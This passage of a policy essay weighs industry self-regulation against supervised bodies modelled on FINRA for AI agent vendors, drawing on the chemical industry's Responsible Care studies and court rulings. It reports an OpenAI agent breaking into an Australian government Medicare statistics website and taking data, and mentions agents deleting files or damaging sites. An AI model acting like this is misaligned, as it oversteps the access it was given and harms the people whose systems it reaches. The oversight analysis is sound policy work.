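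Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough", according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). He wanted Congress to pass a law, with politicians and law enforcement helping to decide which safeguards and monitoring to require. Some policymakers had proposed a "kill switch" that would let federal authorities halt a model. Gates did not object, but thought it would be inadequate without other safeguards.

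Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, said that AI laboratories could not keep judging their own work (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He objects even though he called the European Union's AI Act a "dog's dinner" and in October dismissed the direst warnings from technology leaders as "apocalyptic hyperbole" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*). Clegg was a senior executive at Meta when it created its Oversight Board to review decisions about content on its platforms. The Schwartz Reisman Institute notes that some people regard that board as merely an effort to improve Meta's public relations.

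Safety standards involve choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for a more useful product. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, think democratically accountable people should make those choices, a concern that better enforcement would not resolve. They also doubt that legislatures can turn such choices into technical rules quickly enough, so they propose that governments set the goals and license private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy. Wilkins, who also writes for the Roosevelt Institute, wants public oversight in which workers and civil society take part.

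### Australia's planned regulator

Australia has gone further towards the critics' alternative. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took information. OpenAI told the government in September, almost three months later, and apologised for the breach and the slow response. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for an AI safety regulator, as described in Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

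The regulator would hold every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia to standards set by legislation. Companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use, identify and manage serious risks, and quickly notify the government of incidents. Those incidents would include "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. That wording could cover some harm done by an agent using access its user had granted, which a definition based on "lawful authority" might miss. The government has also accepted an inquiry's recommendation to consider changing the criminal law, because it was unclear whether the June breach was a crime.

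A company that disliked these rules could escape them only by leaving the Australian market, which would be a much bigger loss than resigning from an association. That allows for larger sanctions, but the government had not yet said how large. Breaches would still be hard to detect. In the June case the government learned of the breach when OpenAI reported it, and a company could still keep quiet about the next one. A legal duty to report would raise the penalty for keeping quiet if someone later found out. Like SAFA, the plan targets developers of the most advanced models, so it might not cover a company like HubSpot.

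### What the defenders reply

Defenders of industry codes can answer that a firm's motives matter less than its conduct. If a vendor adds an approval step only to impress customers, the step can still stop a mistaken payment. King and Lenox describe three ways a code without formal penalties might change behaviour. Executives may be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, firms may gradually adopt new norms, and engineers may learn better methods from other members. INPO relied heavily on embarrassment and shared expertise, though it had a federal regulator behind it. The same pressures appear to have been too weak under Responsible Care, since King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than other firms.

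The other reply is that critics compare an industry code with a good law, when the realistic alternative may be no rules at all. Reuters reports that President Trump and other opponents of new AI laws think more regulation would give China the advantage. A public regulator might also work badly. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* points out that companies could capture any form of regulation, not only an industry body, and that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying. The article proposes replacing that lobbying with a formal public process that gives the government a role, so its defence does not cover a private body that meets behind closed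 doors.

The reply that the alternative to a code is no rules has some force in the United States, where a federal law looked unlikely in the short term and a code could hardly displace one. It has less force in Australia, where the government has already promised legislation. It also overlooks that a plausible code can make a law less likely. API's voluntary safety plan must have looked better than nothing in 1993, and the government then went seventeen years without a mandatory rule. Vendors could guard against a similar delay by supporting legislation while they set up their own industry body. Citing the code as a reason to delay a law would strengthen the critics' case.

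## The case for an industry body supervised by government

Vendors could also back a law that gives their industry body real power and has a government agency supervise it. The industry's engineers would still write most of the rules and do most of the checking, but a vendor could not avoid the rules by refusing to join, and the agency could step in if the body was too lenient with its members. The main American proposals of this kind in 2026 followed the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the supervised self-regulatory organization for stockbrokers.

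### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, not-for-profit corporation with more than 3,000 member firms. With few exceptions, federal law requires any firm that trades securities for customers to join, so a firm that quits has to leave the business. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes this budget as almost as large as that of FINRA's supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

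Compulsory membership would let an industry body impose sanctions that vendors would otherwise resign to avoid. The vendor in the earlier example could lose only $3 million by leaving its association, but if the law barred non-members from selling agents, leaving would mean losing its whole American business.

FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as how firms treat customers, supervise employees and keep records. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes need public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. Penalties range from fines and repayment of customers to a permanent bar from the industry.

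A firm accused of a violation gets a hearing before a three-member FINRA panel. It can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and the appeal usually suspends the penalty until the council decides. After that it can appeal to the SEC, which may uphold, change or cancel the penalty, and finally to a federal appeals court.

*Frank Black v. SEC* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, shows how slow this can be. In 2015 FINRA brought charges against Black and his brokerage, which came to include failing to retain emails and fabricating documents. A panel fined them $243,000 and barred Black for life. The council reduced the fines but kept the bar, and Black appealed to the SEC in May 2019. The SEC took until December 2023 to lift the bar, cut the fine to $73,500 and send part of the case back, partly because FINRA had handed over evidence late.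 In March 2026 Black was still challenging the rest in a federal appeals court.

The SEC corrected what it saw as a flawed decision, but by then Black had been barred for more than four years. An agent vendor in his position would probably not survive that long without sales. Suspending every penalty during an appeal would avoid that problem but would let a dangerous vendor keep selling.

### Price collusion and repeat offenders

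Federal supervision of brokers was lighter at first. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, and a 1938 law extended this approach to brokers who traded elsewhere. The 1938 law led to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which became FINRA in 2007. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use". *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) recounts how Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after the self-regulators fell short, allowing it to review more of their rules and disciplinary decisions, rewrite their rules and enforce federal law more directly.

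The stronger powers did not prevent the NASD's worst failure. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, which the NASD owned and policed, quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. A 1994 study by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. As a result, an investor who bought a share and sold it again lost at least 25 cents to the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, when the gap could have been 12.5 cents.

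Soon after newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest stocks began quoting odd eighths. An SEC investigation concluded in 1996 that the NASD had known of evidence of the practice since 1990 but had not investigated it properly, and that dealers had too much influence over its enforcement. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement and separated its regulatory work from running the market. The SEC also required more seats for the public in the NASD's governance.

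The NASD lacked the will to police its members more than the ability to detect the problem, since two outsiders had found the pattern in recorded price quotes. No comparable public data exist on how agent vendors test their products, so a similar failure by their industry body could last much longer. But the SEC could investigate the NASD and force it to reorganise, which nobody could do to an unsupervised association.

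FINRA's record with individual brokers is also mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public disclosure records to follow every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and at some large firms more than 15 per cent did. Roughly a third of those with a record were repeat offenders, and an adviser with past misconduct was five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year.

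The study counts settled customer complaints as misconduct, though firms sometimes settle weak complaints to save legal costs. It also has no comparison group of advisers outside FINRA, so it cannot show whether misconduct would be more common without FINRA. Still, many offenders evidently stay in the business even though FINRA has the power to remove them. The researchers could discover this only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories, which customers can also use to avoid offenders.

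### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Industry would fund it, independent and industry directors would run it, and a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee it. Google cites FINRA and the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid as precedents. It also cites the American Medical Association, which is a poor precedent because doctors don't have to join it and state boards license them.

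In the near term, Google's plan would demand little that leading developers don't already do. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and a professional auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. The developer could fix any problems before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. A developer could pass with weak commitments as long as it kept them. Google wants audits to move to common technical standards once the FARO has some, and only then would they test whether the precautions were good enough.

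Hassabis's essay, published the following month, went further by proposing tests that would eventually become compulsory. It also suggested that the body might coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough. The plan's voluntary first stage is a weakness because an overseer without guaranteed access can evaluate only what the companies let it see, as the Council on Foreign Relations article warns.

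The plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop would have created a body reporting to the SEC. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), it was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI developers frustrated by the government's improvised restrictions. Both industries would have helped set the standards. When the plan became public in July, it was unclear what tests the body would require or who would pay for it.

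Congress has set up supervised self-regulatory bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing under agencies other than the SEC. Fortune therefore overstated the SEC's position when it called it the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them. The SEC has the most experience with the model but, as Thomas later pointed out, lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to test AI models for dangerous cyber or biological abilities.

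### Thomas's blueprint

The most detailed design came from Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had proposed a supervised SRO for AI in April. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out who would belong, who would govern the body and how it would enforce its rules. He argues that Congress would have to pass a law making membership compulsory and the rules binding.

Membership would at first be compulsory for any company maintaining a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Thomas accepts that this threshold measures the scale of training, not what the model can do. A developer with more efficient methods might build a dangerous model and stay below it. He would therefore let the supervising agency replace the threshold with a test of capability, and designate companies that had clearly arranged their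 affairs to avoid it. The body could advise on the threshold but not set it, because existing members would benefit from setting it in their own favour. Google would begin with the same number but might let the FARO develop its replacement.

Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three seats, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Developers would elect the industry members, so no company would have a guaranteed seat. In April, Thomas had suggested one seat per company, but by July he thought that would make the board too large and give individual firms too much influence. Only the board could remove its members. He considers this important because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, which leaves any supervisor open to political pressure.

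A majority of independent seats protects the public only if the people in them remain independent. A new independent member would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents. Thomas wants people whom both groups respect, but this rule would let developers block a candidate known for being strict. The Council on Foreign Relations article raises a related concern about FINRA, that public members' own conflicts of interest can gradually shift a board's priorities.

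Thomas's deadline rule addresses the danger that an industry body will write one set of rules and then stop. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a given subject by a fixed date, and write its own if the body failed to produce an adequate one. For example, it might give the body six months to propose a rule on activity logs for agents. A deadline rule might have shortened the seventeen years that the American Petroleum Institute's safety plan stayed voluntary. But the threat works only if the supervisor is willing to write the rule, and a president who opposed regulation could make sure it wasn't.

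Enforcement would rely mainly on examinations. The body's inspectors, separate from the engineers who design its tests, would review how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff used them. Most disputes would end in an agreed plan to fix the problem. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models to the supervisor. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

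Thomas gives several reasons to expect the inspectors to do their job. The law would require the body to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish the body for failing to do so or act against a developer directly. He also expects members to want their rivals scrutinised, since each rule costs some developers more than others. The Nasdaq scandal suggests that this last reason may not always hold. Every dealer earned more when all of them avoided odd eighths, so none had much reason to complain. If all the leading developers could save money by weakening the same test, they might tolerate it in each other too.

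The money would come from a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate, and the supervisor would approve the budget. This would make the body less dependent on any one developer and let it pay the roughly $1 million a year that Thomas thinks good engineers command. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further and calls for the work of defining "safe" and "tested" to be funded only from outside the industry, because companies that funded their own evaluators would resemble the bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

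### Vendors that train no frontier model

FINRA regulates the firms that sell investments to customers. The proposals for AI would mostly cover the companies that build the underlying models, so they would leave out many of the firms that most resemble brokers. Under Google's plan, HubSpot would have to join only if it developed a frontier model. Google would leave other uses of AI to existing law, with some amendments. Hassabis would exempt non-frontier models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and proposes no duties for a company that builds an agent on someone else's frontier model. The stalled executive order also concerned companies that produce state-of-the-art models.

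Thomas's design reaches a little further. A company deploying an open-weight (downloadable) model would have to choose one from a register of models that had passed safety tests. It would also have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not modified the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. Anyone offering a closed foreign model in the United States would need the body's certification. None of these requirements would apply to HubSpot while its agents ran on OpenAI's models, but a start-up selling an almost identical agent on an open-weight model would have to meet those for open-weight models. HubSpot would still help fund the body, because the levy would raise the price of computing for everyone.

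These proposals would still affect HubSpot's customers indirectly. If a model passed Hassabis's proposed tests for attempts to bypass safety guardrails, every agent built on it might be somewhat safer. The tests would not show whether HubSpot gave an agent too much access to a customer's files or let it send payments without approval. Congress could extend membership to companies that sell agents capable of consequential actions, but the body would then have hundreds or thousands of members. Thomas expects about a dozen and sees the small number as an advantage because inspectors could watch each member closely.

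### Frazier's objection

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, doubts that the industry's part in such a body would last. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that a private organisation with the power to close a company needs close government supervision, and that every added approval and appeal reduces the speed that justified using a private organisation. He sees the 1975 law as a turning point in a long transfer of power to the SEC, which he says results in "federal administration by another name".

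The history supports his prediction that supervision tends to grow. It gives less support to the idea that this growth is a loss, because Congress and the SEC tightened their control after the industry had failed to police itself. In 1990 the NASD still did the daily policing of Nasdaq dealers, and the problem was too little SEC oversight. FINRA still writes most of its own rules, employs its own examiners and brings its own cases. Someone who mainly wants agent vendors to comply has little reason to care whether the resulting arrangement still counts as self-regulation.

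Frazier's point about speed is harder to answer, because the body would lose much of its advantage over an agency if every change to a test for agents needed months of review. Thomas suggested in April that small changes, such as updated benchmarks, could take effect at once, as minor FINRA rules do. He would also limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit the body's rules and require the supervisor to give reasons. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but says it has never done so. So the case for a supervised private body rests largely on what Congress is likely to pass.

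### What the courts allow

American constitutional law requires some of this supervision. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private organisation may exercise government power only if it "functions subordinately" to a public agency. This rule would apply to an AI body with compulsory membership and binding penalties, but it would not normally apply to SAFA, because no law would force a company to join.

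The main test of FINRA's position involves Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices. It ordered the firm to repay more than $2.3 million and stop these practices. While Alpine appealed within FINRA, FINRA concluded that the firm had violated the order more than 35,000 times, and in April 2023 it started a fast-track case to expel it. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that FINRA could not use this process to expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. In its *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), the law firm Sidley stressed that the ruling was narrow but thought it left FINRA open to further challenges.

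FINRA then changed its rules so that a fast-track expulsion waits for SEC review. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, and in April 2026 a federal trial judge dismissed the rest of its lawsuit. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she held FINRA to be a private body and sufficiently subordinate to the SEC. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine planned to appeal again. FINRA has kept most of its powers, but it can no longer expel a member quickly without the SEC.

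The horse-racing cases are less reassuring. In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could not reject a rule over a policy disagreement. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question them. A federal appeals court struck down this arrangement in 2022, and Congress responded by letting the FTC change the Authority's rules.

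That settled the dispute over rule-writing but not over enforcement. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) upheld the Authority's power to write rules but struck down its enforcement powers. The judges objected that the Authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and seek court orders without the FTC's approval. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reported that another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had upheld the same law in December 2025 because it found that the FTC had the final say over both rules and enforcement. A third case was then pending in the Eighth Circuit, according to Horse Racing Nation's *Federal appeals court upholds ruling that HISA is constitutional*. The law firm FBT Gibbons (2026) expected the dispute to return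 to the Supreme Court.

Thomas's plan seems to fit these decisions fairly well on rules, because the supervising agency would have to approve all of them. Giving the agency the power to enforce the rules directly, and reserving the heaviest penalties for it, should also help. The examinations are the weak point, because an inspector who could demand a developer's training records without the agency's consent would have a power much like those the Fifth Circuit rejected. Congress could require the agency to approve each contested demand and each serious penalty, with short deadlines so that appeals did not drag on as Black's did.

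### Several specialised evaluators

Frazier would separate the jobs that FINRA combines. Private organisations would develop tests and audit models, each covering one area of risk and supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models were capable enough to need testing and set a minimum standard for all the evaluators. The private organisations could certify a model provisionally or recommend repairs. A federal agency would have to impose any fine, suspension or ban itself, or review it promptly before it took effect.

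Frazier hopes competition would improve the tests, and evaluators who audited one another would expose those that were too lenient. In his longer paper (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026), he accepts that government lacks the expertise to do the testing alone. The plan would probably be easier to defend in court, since the private bodies would have little power to coerce anyone.

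Competition could also weaken enforcement. A developer might look for the evaluator with the easiest tests. Frazier recognises this danger and would address it with the common minimum standard, but someone in government would then have to check whether each evaluator met it. Thomas made a similar objection to Hadfield and Clark's licensed private regulators, arguing that the government's experts would end up repeating the auditors' work.

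Agents are also hard to assign to a single area of risk. A travel agent built on a frontier model might expose a passport number, charge the wrong card and cancel a flight in one task. The cyber evaluator might examine the leak, while other agencies, or nobody, examined the mistaken payment and the cancelled flight. Congress could fix this by making one evaluator responsible for finished agents, with authority to test their permissions, approval steps and logs together, but Frazier's plan does not include such an evaluator.

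## Did the chemical industry's code make plants safer?

The three positions lead to different predictions about what firms do after adopting a code, but most industries lack the data to test them. The American chemical industry is an exception. Since 1987 its larger plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the federal government, and employers must also report accidents that kill a worker or put at least three in hospital. Economists can compare chemical makers that belong to the industry's trade association with those that don't. Their work has made Responsible Care, the association's code, the most closely measured code of its kind.

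### What members agreed to do

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans who viewed the chemical industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output.

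The code contains more than 100 management practices, covering emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, the prevention of fires and leaks, workers' health, transport, and customers' safe use of products. Like the rule on waste, they mostly let each firm choose its own targets. A code for AI agents would be similar if it required vendors to test before release but let each vendor set the pass mark.

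Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association told companies in one publication to "move at the pace that's right for them", and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the code's first decade, the association expelled nobody for failing to follow it.

Outsiders who tested the code's promise of openness got little response. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that a campaign group phoned 192 member plants in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Fewer than 20 plants answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other companies' staff in 1996, but when the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

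In 2002 the association approved certification by outside auditors. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and members had to renew it every three years. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) reports that the association also changed its leadership, partly because of articles suggesting that the code had not reduced pollution. The new leaders reportedly disciplined some lax members.

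### The first pollution study

King and Lenox followed about 3,600 plants owned by roughly 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The federal emissions database covers food colouring as well as chemicals once used as war gases, so they gave more weight to the more toxic substances. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

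Members were dirtier than similar firms when the code began, which is consistent with adverse selection. They were also larger and better known, which suggests that some joined to protect a valuable name. King and Lenox found no sign that dirtier firms kept joining in greater numbers or that cleaner ones left.

From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, and improvement sped up after the code began in 1990, but only among firms outside the association. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned public attention towards the firms that had not joined. If so, the code did some good that comparing members with non-members would miss, and most of the later studies have the same problem.

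The finding that members did worse is uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the effect of membership was so small that it could have been due to chance. Few firms joined or left after 1990, so that test had little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that members improved faster than other firms.

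Some of the data were also poor. King and Lenox estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from the yearly change in production that plants report. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of their own study, that a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report this change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

### Allowing for who joins

A larger problem is that firms choose whether to join. A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join to get help or to improve its image. Its plants would then do worse than non-members' plants even if the code had no effect. If conscientious firms were the ones that joined, the comparison would make the code look more effective than it was.

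Economists try to address this with an instrumental variable, something that makes a firm more likely to join but can affect the plant under study only through membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs it less because it must do some of the work anyway. Once Dow joins, the code also applies to its plant in Louisiana, where nobody has applied any pressure. Researchers can therefore test whether plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more or less when their owner faces pressure elsewhere.

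To illustrate the calculation, suppose members own 60 per cent of plants whose owners face pressure elsewhere and 40 per cent of similar plants whose owners don't. Suppose also that the first group pollutes 3 per cent more on average. If membership is the only possible reason, an extra 20 percentage points of membership raises average pollution by 3 per cent, so membership must raise a plant's pollution by 3 ÷ 0.2, or 15 per cent.

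Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They found that membership in the chemical industry's code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the code. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset about four years of that decline.

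An instrument based on a firm's other plants can't be used for firms with only one plant, so for the full sample the economists used other predictors of membership, including whether a firm had belonged to the association before the code existed. Many of these earlier members had presumably joined for lobbying or technical advice and then had to accept the code to stay.

The method depends on pressure in New Jersey having no other effect in Louisiana. If Dow's engineers learned a technique at one plant and used it at the other, the code would look better than it was, so this can't explain the bad result. Dow may instead have spent its pollution budget in New Jersey and neglected Louisiana. This is more worrying, because the pressure would then have caused damage that the study attributes to the code.

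The estimate also changed a lot between versions. The draft, which covered 2,735 plants, measured air pollution per employee. In a simple comparison, members' plants polluted about 20 per cent more. With the instruments, the difference shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent, with a margin of error from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. Most of the original gap therefore reflected which firms had joined. The published version estimated a 15.1 per cent increase in pollution relative to plant size, above the draft's margin of error. Neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average, and that conclusion is more reliable than any particular figure for the increase.

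The draft also found that the plants that had been dirtiest did better under the code than the cleaner ones, perhaps because they had more to learn from other members. The cleaner plants were more likely to join and then fail to improve, which looks like moral hazard. The draft found a clear reduction in pollution attributable to the code at only about 1 per cent of members' plants.

### Accidents

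The same two economists then ran the first test of whether an industry's code had reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants and 1,867 firms over the same years. Their slides for the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, list 304 accidents serious enough for employers to report. Members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year and other firms had 1.12. But members' plants were larger and operated in more hazardous branches of the industry, so the raw comparison was biased against them.

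This time the instrument was the proportion of a firm's toxic emissions that the Clean Air Act classes as hazardous air pollutants. Firms must control these pollutants by law, so one that emits a lot of them is in a similar position to Dow in the earlier example. In these data, such firms joined more often. The economists argue that the proportion does not directly affect accidents. Equipment that burns or absorbs gases before they leave a chimney doesn't stop a worker from falling or pressure from building up in a tank.

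With this correction the result reversed. Membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 per cent. The reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants, or 85.9 per cent, for accidents that involved leaks, fires and similar failures, or violations of safety rules related to the code.

These reductions are hard to believe as reported. They imply that without the code, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at other firms. The estimate for code-related accidents implies 6.70 such accidents per 100 plants without the code. Both figures can't be right, because code-related accidents are a subset of all accidents. The main results were also significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard that a code with no effect would still meet about one time in ten. The study found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

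A simpler method, called matching, gave a more plausible estimate. The economists compared members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics, and found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. They valued a reduction of that size at $180 million a year. But matching can't correct for differences that the records leave out, such as how seriously managers already took safety.

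Li and colleagues applied a similar model to later data, from 1995 to 2010, and found no significant reduction in members' accidents. They suggest that the code may have worked only in its early years and for the firms that joined first, or that the rest of the industry caught up. Federal rules on preventing chemical accidents, introduced in 1992, could have helped other firms catch up. The earlier result may also have been partly due to chance.

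*The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017) reports in a later appendix that firms with a higher proportion of hazardous air pollutants were less likely to be members. This reverses the earlier pattern and gives a further reason to doubt the instrument. Either pattern is possible, since a firm already paying for new equipment might find the code cheap to follow or might not want another expense. The reversal doesn't prove that the first study was wrong, but it weakens the explanation on which its largest estimates depend.

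### After outside certification

If firms had been exploiting self-assessment, compulsory certification should have made them improve. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, tested this at 1,136 plants belonging to 566 firms between 1996 and 2010. They measured how members' accident rate changed after 2005 and subtracted the change at other chemical plants over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new federal rule. They found no significant effect of certification on accidents.

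Their 2014 draft, which used a larger sample, had too few accidents to make a clear answer likely. Members had 32 accidents in the ten years before certification (3.2 a year) and 23 in the six years after it (3.8 a year). Other firms averaged about six a year in both periods. The draft's margin of error ranged from a fall of about half in members' accident rate to a rise of about three-quarters, so certification could have prevented many accidents without the study detecting it.

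The researchers also had to assume that any firm listed as a member in both 2001 and 2005 had stayed in between, because the association refused repeated requests for its membership records. Members knew from 2002 that certification was coming. If they improved while preparing for it, some of the benefit would appear in the "before" period and make certification look less effective.

Pollution is easier to study because every plant in the database reports a figure each year. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other firms' plants, 821 in all, over the same fifteen years. An early version of their work had reported a reduction in emissions, but in the 2019 paper they found no discernible effect of certification. One possible reason is that the auditors certified a firm's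 management system, and a firm can run an orderly system without polluting less.

### What members gained

The code seems to have done more to protect share prices than to make plants safer. Barnett and King studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone. For the five days after each accident, they measured how far the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations departed from what would be expected given the wider market's movements.

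Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. Between Bhopal and the adoption of the code, the loss rose to about 1.1 per cent, or $11 million for a company worth $1 billion. After the code began, it was negligible. The improvement came from accidents at member firms, which now reduced other firms' value by less. Members' shares were no better protected than non-members' when an accident happened at another firm, so firms outside the association benefited without having to follow the code.

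Barnett and King think better communication is the most likely reason. Members held thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and companies helped each other respond when something went wrong. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. But Barnett and King did not measure communication. Investors may instead have believed that the plants were becoming safer, or something else may have changed around 1990. The researchers found no significant evidence that memories of Bhopal had faded.

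These results help critics of industry enforcement more than its supporters. Supporters can point out that the results confirm that firms share a reputation and will cooperate to protect it. But the industry repaired its reputation in years when its members were not reducing pollution faster than other firms.

Members also received some relief from regulators. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. They focused on planned inspections because accidents and complaints, which depend on how a plant is performing at the time, trigger most of the others. They found that members had fewer planned inspections than other firms, and possibly more lenient ones, but were still about as likely to be inspected at all.

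Membership might lead to fewer inspections, but frequent inspections might also push a firm to join. The study tried to separate the two effects by modelling the decision to join, an approach set out in an earlier draft, *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2016). If it succeeded, the agency was inspecting members less often because they had joined a code whose effect on safety was uncertain. A government that relaxed its checks on any AI agent vendor with an industry certificate would be taking the same risk.

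### More pollution but fewer accidents

Taken at face value, the two 2013 studies imply that the same code made members' plants both more polluting and safer during the same years. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to who bears the harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, at an average cost of about $26 million in the research they cite, and can also bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Pollution mostly harms people outside the plant. Several of the chemicals in the federal database were unregulated, so a firm that released less of them might gain nothing. On this account, a code without sanctions can help firms make changes that are already in their interest, but can't make them act at their own expense to benefit others.

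AI agents can cause both kinds of harm. A vendor whose agent deletes a customer's files will probably lose the customer. If the agent damages a stranger's website while doing what the customer asked, the vendor may lose nothing unless someone traces the damage to the vendor.

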